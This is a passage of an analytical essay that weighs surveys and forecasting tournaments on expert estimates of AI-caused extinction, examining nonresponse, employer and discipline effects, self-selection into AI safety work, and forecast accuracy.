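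Another problem is that respondents gave extinction from human inability to control advanced AI a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. The second includes the first, so it must be at least as likely. In 2023, people who saw the narrower question gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the broader one. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, and the 2023 groups were large enough that a difference of this size would rarely arise by chance. Naming a specific cause apparently made catastrophe easier to imagine.

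Critics also doubt that people who write "5%" mean it, since AI researchers might, like the college graduates, give far lower estimates after seeing examples of very unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a minuscule number. The reply is persuasive about the upper half of the answers, but many of those who wrote 1% or 2% might have given a far smaller number in a different format.

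Headlines can also exaggerate the results by reporting them as the risk of extinction alone. The questions ask about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know how respondents divided their estimates between the two. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in written comments. If half of a typical estimate was for disempowerment, a median of 5% would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction.

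Some people also distrust the survey's funding, because Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 edition and also funds AI safety research. Grace replies that she has found it easy to raise money for such work, so she has little reason to please a funder. Much of the budget went to paying respondents, which reduces nonresponse bias. This is a fair answer to a charge of deliberate distortion, but it does not address the milder possibility that people who worry about extinction write questions that seem neutral to them but leading to others, as the survey's questions did to Dietterich.

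### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had all published at top AI venues. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says the team emailed 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

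On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Only 10% of the people invited responded, so without assumptions about the rest, the share of all invitees who would give at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

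Opinion shifted less than you would expect from the doubling of the median. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more respondents choose the higher figure. The mean, pooled across the three wordings, rose much less, from about 16.6% in 2023 to about 18.2% in 2024.

A small change in who responded could also account for the jump. If researchers whose estimate was at least 10% were just 5% more likely to respond than others, they would make up slightly less than half of everyone invited, and the median for that whole group would be below 10%. The response rate was lower than in 2023, so the survey may not have attracted the same mix of people. The rise in the median is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers as a whole became more worried between the two surveys, though they may well have. It is stronger evidence that substantial worry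 is common, because the response bias would have to be much larger for the true median to be 1%.

Respondents were divided over whether AI development should slow down. According to Portfolio, 34% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% the current speed. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. If the survey had mainly attracted people alarmed about AI, a clear majority would probably have favored slowing down.

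### Which researchers get an invitation

A survey can represent only the people it was sent to, even if all of them answer. In a discussion thread under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic doubted that such a broad group were all experts. Another reader replied that the survey was meant to cover people who publish machine-learning research, and that nobody had claimed they were experts on risk. This reader did not think the 15% response rate seriously undermined the main conclusions, but said that anyone who thought nonresponse made the survey worthless should stop citing it, even for the parts they liked.

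A list based on publications also probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI, because those companies have published less and less at these venues in recent years. AI Impacts acknowledges this, according to Portfolio. People in industry who were invited in 2023 were also less likely to respond. This makes the survey's estimates lower than those of AI researchers as a whole if staff at the leading companies are as worried as Jacob Coxon and his colleagues say, or higher if they are mostly confident.

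O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) recruited AI researchers in a similar way and got about 1.5 times as many responses as the 2023 survey, but the response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts. When asked an open question about their concerns, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as the main one. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still be more concerned about misinformation or job losses, which seem much more likely. The AI Impacts respondents also chose misinformation most often when they rated a list of possible concerns. The share of researchers who name extinction unprompted and the median estimate they give when asked for a number measure different things, so neither can be used to correct the other.

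Other surveys choose their experts more narrowly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. Its 272 participants included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. To qualify, they needed substantial knowledge, experience or research contributions in identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI.

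The Delphi team invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels where it could track responses, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. That is higher than the 15% response rate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the other 109 participants, 40% of the total, came through channels with no known response rate, so for them nobody can calculate even the very wide limits that a 15% response rate allows.

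The difference in whom the two studies invited matters more than the difference in their response rates. A researcher who improves image recognition and has never thought about catastrophe belongs on AI Impacts' list but would not meet the Delphi study's definition of an expert. The Delphi panel should therefore know more about the harms it was asked to rate, and is probably more concerned about them, than AI researchers in general. Even if all 826 people had replied, their answers would have represented only people who work on AI's harms. A regulator who took those answers as the views of the whole field would probably overestimate how worried it is.

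## How estimates differ by employer and profession

Estimates differ widely even among people who work on AI risk, and in 2021 a specialist's employer was one of the best predictors of their estimate.

### A survey of AI risk specialists

In May 2021 a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* lists the recipients as MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Forty-four people replied, or about 38%.

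Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical AI safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%. These figures cover more than extinction, since a future in which humanity survives but wastes most of its potential would also count.

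The answers are public without the respondents' names. The table gives answers to the second question by employer, leaving out one person who gave a range of 10% to 90%.

| Employer | People | Mean | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66%, 98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15%, 63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 43% | 6%, 50% |
| FHI | 10 | 27% | 15% | 10%, 56% |
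| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% | 2%, 30% |
| Not stated | 16 | 45% | 35% | 3%, 95% |

All five people at MIRI gave higher answers than any of the 22 people who named another employer. Five people is a tiny sample, but if employer made no difference, the five highest answers would all come from MIRI only about 1 time in 80,000. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer.

The gap may still be smaller than it looks. Five of the people who did not state an employer gave answers of 70% or more. If worried staff outside MIRI were more inclined to leave out their employer, the averages for their organisations are too low. The individual answers were also unstable. One Berkeley respondent wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily shift their answer by tens of percentage points.

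The difference between MIRI and the rest did not surprise people who knew the field. Before the results came out, one reader predicted a mean risk estimate of about 50% at MIRI and 10% elsewhere. The actual means on the second question were 80% and 28%, so the reader's predictions were both too low. The surveyor had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put a risk close to the one in the first question above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those employers (58%) did.

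The overall result can depend on which organisations reply. In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a similar survey to 135 safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was about 10%. The mean was 23%. One of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021. If MIRI staff had made up the same share in 2021 as in 2020, the 2021 mean among people who named an employer would have been 29% instead of 37%.

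The answer format may account for some of the remaining gap. The 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The 2021 survey let people write any number. Its respondents also knew that the person asking worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, which may have influenced their answers.

Estimates also differed by profession. In 2021, the median answer to the second question was 35% among the 26 people who had done only technical safety research, and about 17% among the ten who had done only governance or strategy research. Four of the 26 were from MIRI, and without them the technical median falls to 30%. The rest of the gap could easily be chance, since the governance and strategy group had only ten people.

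In the 2020 survey, people tended to worry slightly more about dangers from their own field. Policy specialists gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical specialists to AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom found a larger difference. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave estimates of around 20%, while technical AI researchers gave estimates of around 7%. In both groups, the least interested people may not have replied, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

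### Company staff and academics

Whether respondents work in industry or academia seems to matter much less than whether they work at MIRI. The two groups gave equal medians in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and similar answers in Field's survey, where only the safety researchers' answers were very different.

The 2021 survey doesn't settle the comparison either, because which group looks more worried depends on whether one compares means or medians. The six OpenAI respondents had a lower mean than the twelve people at the two university centres (21% against 29%) but a higher median (26% against 15%).

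"Industry" is also a broad category. It includes people who forecast demand for supermarkets as well as the small group who train the most advanced models. Even if that group made up a tenth of the industry respondents and all of them were extremely worried, the industry median would hardly move. The equal medians in 2023 therefore don't show whether most staff at the leading companies share the alarm that some at OpenAI and Anthropic have expressed publicly. Finding out would require an anonymous survey that put the same question to a random sample of those staff and a sample of academics in the same specialities.

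### Official ratings and personal estimates

Respondents to the 2021 survey gave their personal views, and MIRI as an organisation did not put the risk at 80%. A company's published risk assessment can also differ from its employees' personal estimates. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that the model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "low". In the same month, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10% for extinction within ten years.

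It would be easy to conclude that the company is officially hiding what its staff believe. But the rating is for a model that exists now, while Hubinger's estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose that the risk is 0.1% this year and grows by half each year as models become more capable. It would then be about 3.8% in the tenth year, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the decade would be:

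1 − (0.999 × 0.9985 × … × 0.962) ≈ 0.11, or 11%

A person with these beliefs could approve a rating of "low" for the current model and still give a ten-year estimate above 10% without being evasive. "Low" also covers a range of numbers, so two people whose estimates for the current model differ by a factor of ten might both accept it.

The official rating may be too low, since a company has to defend its rating to customers and regulators, and a higher one could force it to delay a product. Comparing the rating with an employee's fears about the 2030s can't test this. A fairer test would be to ask the people who examined Opus 5.5 for anonymous estimates of the harm this model could cause over the period the rating covers. If most of their estimates were clearly not low, that would be good evidence that the company is holding back in its official rating.

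### Toxicologists and their employers

Outside AI, researchers have documented for decades that experts' judgments of risk differ by employer. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) reported a survey of American toxicologists. One item said that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. In industry, 22% of toxicologists agreed, less than half the share at universities or in government.

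Two later surveys, both reported by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, repeated the item. *Intuitive Toxicology II* covers a survey sent to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) covers a survey of all 857 members of the British one. The table gives the share who agreed.

| Survey | Replies | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
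| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between industry and universities is 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Chance could quite easily produce a gap as large as the Canadian or British one, but industry had the lowest figure in all three countries.

The same people also judged animal tests in general, with no mention of cancer. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. This gap did not hold when a test found that a chemical caused cancer. In Canada, the three groups trusted the tests about equally without the mention of cancer, but mentioning it cut agreement by 26 percentage points in industry and by 12 or 13 in the other two groups.

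This difference need not be special pleading for employers' products. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the American study by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, calls it an "affiliation bias" but also describes it as a natural result of ambiguous science. Toxicologists had good reason to doubt a positive cancer test. In Britain, 86% of all the toxicologists agreed that such tests can overestimate the human risk, because some cancers appear only at doses high enough to damage tissue. Agreement also fell there when the item mentioned cancer, by 22 points among industry toxicologists and by 15 among government toxicologists, who had no chemicals to sell.

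Slovic and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of the employer from other differences between the groups. The Canadian industry toxicologists had more experience with product testing and work with human subjects, while the academics spent more time on research and had less experience assessing risks.

British academics rated several hazards as more dangerous than industry toxicologists did. An employer's interest could plausibly explain the gap for prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, but less plausibly for alcohol and suntanning. Academics may be more cautious in general. They were also more often women, who made up 38% of the academic respondents and 23% of those in industry, and women rated nearly every hazard higher than men did. However, if women's ratings of a hazard were 20 percentage points higher than men's, the larger share of women among academics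 would explain only about 3 points of the gap between academia and industry.

### Physicists, biologists and nuclear waste

A person's discipline can have a similar effect. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, particularly on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

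Views also varied by employer, independently of research field. Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants or for federal organisations or private research laboratories. The differences were statistically significant, though even modest differences can be significant in a sample of this size.

Federal scientists were in the less worried group, so the split was not simply between public and private employers. The respondents appear to be the Colorado and New Mexico scientists whom Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed by mail for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. Both states had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear materials, so the federal government was partly the builder of what state and local governments had to live with. Nonresponse is less of a worry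 here than in the AI surveys, because the reported response rates were 67% in Colorado and 75% in New Mexico.

No discipline is obviously the one to trust on AI risk, because some experts know how the systems work and others know the societies, pathogens or weapons that the systems might affect. Each profession may judge its own part of the problem well and guess at the rest.

### What a gap can show

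If two groups give different averages for the same probability, at least one average must be wrong by half the gap or more. The 2021 averages of 80% and 28% are 52 points apart, so at least one of the two groups, the MIRI respondents or the others, was off by at least 26 points on average. This holds whatever the true figure is, so the gap doesn't show which group was closer.

However, the correct estimate depends on the available evidence, and company staff may have evidence that outsiders lack. The two groups could therefore both reason perfectly and still disagree. If they pooled what they knew, at least one would have to change its estimate.

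Equal averages don't prove that the estimates are accurate either. The toxicology surveys suggest that AI company staff would give lower estimates than academics, but Field and AI Impacts found little difference. This could mean that employers have little influence, or that AI companies attract worried people and their culture then makes them calmer. In the second case, the averages could match even though both effects are strong.

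Estimates can differ between employers for four reasons. A company may hire people who already hold certain views, or lose the people who don't. Its staff may influence one another, or they may learn something outsiders do not know. Each explanation implies something different about the estimates of people who change employers.

| Source of the gap | Before they join | While they work there | After they leave |
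|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Their estimates already resemble those of their future colleagues | No change | No change |
| Departure | Their estimates resemble those of people who never join | No change, but those who disagree with colleagues leave sooner | No change |
| Workplace influence | Their estimates resemble those of people who never join | Their estimates move towards their colleagues' | Their estimates drift back, or towards those at the next employer |
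| Inside knowledge | Their estimates resemble those of people who never join | Their estimates change once they see unpublished results | The change lasts until newer evidence replaces it |

Suppose that a company's staff put the risk of AI catastrophe at 12% on average, and academics put it at 5%. Suppose also that researchers who move from universities to the company average 8% just before the move and 12% two years later. Hiring then accounts for three points of the seven-point gap, and the other four arose after the researchers joined. If those who later return to universities still say 12%, their estimates probably rose because they learned something, but if they fall back to 8%, their colleagues' opinions more likely caused the rise.

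Such a study would also need to follow academics who stayed where they were, because news about AI changes everyone's estimates. If their average estimate rose by two points over the same two years, only two of the four points would be due to the company. The answers would have to be anonymous throughout. Otherwise, a person who had only become free to speak would seem to have changed their mind.

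Some ambiguity would remain even then, because former colleagues often stay friends, so a workplace's influence can outlast the job, and inside knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The effect of departures on a workplace's average is easier to detect, by comparing the estimates of people who soon leave with those of people who stay. The 2021 survey was sent to people who had recently left OpenAI, but the published answers do not identify them. If the most worried staff had been the most likely to leave, the average estimate at OpenAI would have fallen without anyone there becoming less worried.

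## Whether concern comes before expertise or follows from it

AI safety researchers may be more worried than other AI researchers because worried people choose the field, or because studying the risk made them worried. Agreement among specialists adds little to the evidence if they were worried before they entered the field, but their worry may reflect something they learned if it came from studying the risk.

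If worry leads people to study AI risk, safety researchers should have had high estimates before they read much about it, and reading should have changed those estimates little. If study leads to worry instead, their estimates should have started out like everyone else's and risen as they read. The two explanations differ most in what they predict for people who meet the subject by chance, such as students assigned by lottery to a course on AI risk. These students should become more worried than students on other courses only if study causes worry.

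Concern could lead someone to study the risk, and studying it could then increase their concern. Suppose one person puts the risk at 3% and another puts it at 0.5%. Only the first decides to read about it, and the reading doubles their estimate to 6%. The first person's estimate is then twelve times the second's, but it was already six times as high before the reading.

### Familiarity with AI safety

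Field asked his 111 AI experts how well they knew terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goals are. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

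The people least familiar with AI safety terms were also the least concerned. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to learn the vocabulary, so the same pattern could appear even if reading the research had never changed anyone's mind.

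The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The ten or so safety researchers alone could have produced most of that correlation. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points below everyone else's. If they also scored two points higher for familiarity, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the correlation would be about −0.19 even with no link between familiarity and agreement among the other hundred respondents.

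The most concerned respondents in Field's sample knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods than the others did. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), by contrast, students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely than others to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of all respondents agreed. This difference among students also fits both explanations, because students usually choose their classes.

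In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates, but even those who had thought little about them gave a median of 5%.

The respondents who had thought most about the risks gave higher estimates. Grace and colleagues argue from this that examples of very unlikely events would probably not lower AI researchers' estimates as drastically as they lowered college graduates'. But this assumes that thinking about the risk raised the respondents' estimates. If they thought about it because they were already worried, their answers are weak evidence of how further thought would change everyone else's estimates.

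### Before and after a public event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it measured the same people's views before and after the event. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a co-author of the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study.

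The audience arrived with a median estimate of about 50%, and people who had heard little about the subject were about as worried as those who had heard a lot. This suggests that worry or curiosity brought people to the event whether or not they knew much about AI. People who knew little and cared little probably stayed at home, so knowledge may still make a difference elsewhere.

People who had heard little beforehand raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points during the event, compared with 10 points for people with moderate exposure and 3 for those who had heard a great deal. The ten self-described experts lowered their estimates by 4 points on average, though only two of them changed their answer.

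This is good evidence that hearing the arguments can increase worry, especially among people who have not heard them before. It is much weaker evidence that expertise increases worry, because an hour of exposure does not make someone an expert. By the end, people who had started out knowing less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey.

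The study also had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic speak, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the strength of the arguments and how much from listening to a persuasive speaker. Attendees answered the second questionnaire straight after the event, when some may have felt pressure to give a higher number, and the rise may not have lasted. Forty people completed only the first questionnaire. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the measured average rise is too large.

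### Eight weeks of argument

Longer study had much less effect in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

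Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and discussing them online and in video calls. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. The concerned group had 11 people, so its median is one person's answer, and one or two people could have caused the five-point fall.

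If study reliably made people worried, 80 hours of it should have moved the sceptics further. The institute found moderate evidence that they had engaged with the other side and understood it, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But it had recruited people because they disagreed strongly. Anyone easily persuaded by the arguments may already have changed their mind, and so would not have qualified as a sceptic. The result shows that committed sceptics can study the subject at length without becoming worried, but it is weak evidence about people who have not yet formed a view.

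Small shifts are also common when researchers with opposing views work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects in general, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The two groups in the AI project did not disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow:

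- how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics giving 30%.

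Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. These starting points could easily affect who chooses to study AI risk, because someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments is unlikely to enjoy a field that relies on them and may leave early or never join. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates, so they might learn more from experiments on AI systems than from further reading.

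### Researchers who became worried late

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both worked on AI for decades before they became prominent in 2023 for warning about its dangers. Fear of an AI catastrophe probably did not draw either of them into the field, so their cases are evidence against the claim that concern always comes before expertise.

But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, remains unworried. To learn how expertise affects people's views, one would need to know how many other senior researchers examined the arguments and remained unworried, and how many stopped worrying without saying so publicly.

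Even a complete list of converts could mislead. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 senior researchers are unworried and 100 are worried, and that 5% of each group switch sides for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Forty-five people become worried and five stop worrying, a ratio of nine to one, only because there were more unworried people to convert.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion has a similar gap between specialists and their colleagues. Helen De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites a survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. Two later surveys found gaps of 49 and 46 percentage points. Studying the subject might have convinced the specialists that God exists, or believers might be more likely to choose it.

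De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had specialised in the field and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity as a motive, so for many of them belief came before specialisation. A third mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their faith.

Their changes of belief point the same way. In the whole sample, 17 people had gone from religious belief to nonbelief or agnosticism, and 13 had gone in the other direction. The effect on the balance is easiest to see among the 118 people who were theists, atheists or agnostics when they answered:

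| | Theists | Atheists and agnostics |
|---|---|---|
| When surveyed | 85 | 33 |
| Of these, people who had changed sides | 11 | 12 |
| Before those changes | 86 | 32 |

The balance between theists and non-theists was almost the same before people changed their beliefs as after, so the field's large theist majority seems to come from who entered it. This is a rough reconstruction from people's own accounts. Some of them changed their beliefs before they specialised, and the survey would miss anyone who lost both their faith and their interest in the subject.

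The number of converts is again a poor guide to the effect of study. Almost equal numbers gained and lost belief, but they made up 34% of the original nonbelievers and only 14% of the original believers. The arguments for theism may be stronger, or people who had recently found religion may have been more likely to take up the subject.

De Cruz argues that self-selection alone is not a compelling reason for philosophers to revise their views. A Christian who realises that his upbringing led him into the field has not learned from this that his conclusions are wrong. She is more concerned that specialists surrounded by people who agree with them may overestimate how widely their views are accepted.

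A safety researcher could make the same defence, but it is less useful to an outsider who has not examined the arguments and is relying on how many specialists accept them. If most of those specialists agreed before they began studying the subject, their number is weak evidence that the arguments are good. Still, study may do more to shape views about AI than views about religion, because few people grow up in families that fear AI, and new AI systems keep providing evidence of a kind that philosophers of religion do not have.

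### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that focuses on technologies other than AI, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the increase.

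Only 87 people finished the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also could not show what months of study would do, because each text took less than five minutes to read.

A better experiment would start with AI researchers who had not chosen to study risk, and pay them enough that nearly all agreed to take part. Everyone would first give an anonymous estimate of the risk. The organisers would then randomly assign some participants to spend several weeks studying the best arguments for and against an AI catastrophe, and others to spend as long on an unrelated AI topic. Everyone would give new estimates at the end and again a year later. If estimates differ between people by about a factor of ten, as in the threshold model of who joins the safety field, each group would need about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the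 estimated risk.

If the group that studied risk became more worried than the other group, that would show that studying risk causes worry. It would not show that the worry was justified, since a persuasive but one-sided reading list could have the same effect. Two more groups could test this, one reading only warnings and the other only sceptical arguments. If each group's views moved a long way towards what it had read, the views of specialists would depend heavily on what their field gives newcomers to read.

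The same experiment could measure selection. After the final estimates, the organisers could offer every participant a paid year of AI safety research. They could then compare the estimates that those who accepted and those who declined had given before reading anything. If worry leads people into the field, those who accepted would have started with higher estimates.

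## Whether the direction of the error can be known

Only outcomes can show whether estimates by people who study AI risk are too high or too low, although an experiment could show whether studying the risk makes people worried. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to avoid the long wait for outcomes. It asked the same people about extinction by 2100 and about events only a few years away, to see whether those who were more accurate about the near events tended to hold a particular view of extinction risk.

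### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in fields related to existential risk. The experts had applied to take part. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to passages of the tournament's report that readers quote under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. This checked that the experts knew their subjects, but according to the report, nobody can claim that they represent the experts in their fields.

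The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, nearly eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The gap was about as wide for nuclear war, where one reader gives the medians as 0.55% for experts and 0.074% for superforecasters, a ratio of 7.4. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. A general difference in outlook, such as how fragile people think civilisation is, explains this pattern better than the AI experts' knowledge of AI does. Effective altruism could also have produced it by attracting people who worry about all these dangers.

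Few participants changed their minds, although the institute paid them for persuading others. Some later blamed the format, recalling waits of more than a week for replies, hastily written notes that were hard to follow, and arguments with teammates they knew only by anonymous usernames. But the adversarial collaboration of 2023 used video calls, and its two sides still ended far apart.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean that better judges of evidence see less danger. But someone whose own view is close to the middle of a group will find the group easier to predict, whether or not the group is right.

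Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. The pattern could also arise without bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would give the same answers. The suggested bias could also affect sceptics, because a very low forecast for 2100 is unlikely to embarrass them soon either.

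The same worried participants overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This error is harder to excuse, because the tournament recorded those forecasts and they were lower than the worried participants had predicted. It shows that they misjudged how many people agreed with them, but it doesn't show whether they misjudged AI.

### The short-range questions

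The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

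| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are not independent evidence, because advances in the same kind of model lay behind all of them. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the results were bound to happen together, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

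Some forecasting researchers therefore count the errors from 2022 to 2026 as one large miss and expect forecasts of AI to improve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusting a little, doesn't work for AI. The misses have continued. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

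On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction, expecting more progress than occurred. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

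The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals in both did much better than members of the public but did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and the noise would hide a modest correlation.

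### Faster progress and the chance of catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the danger. But an estimate of catastrophe has at least two parts:

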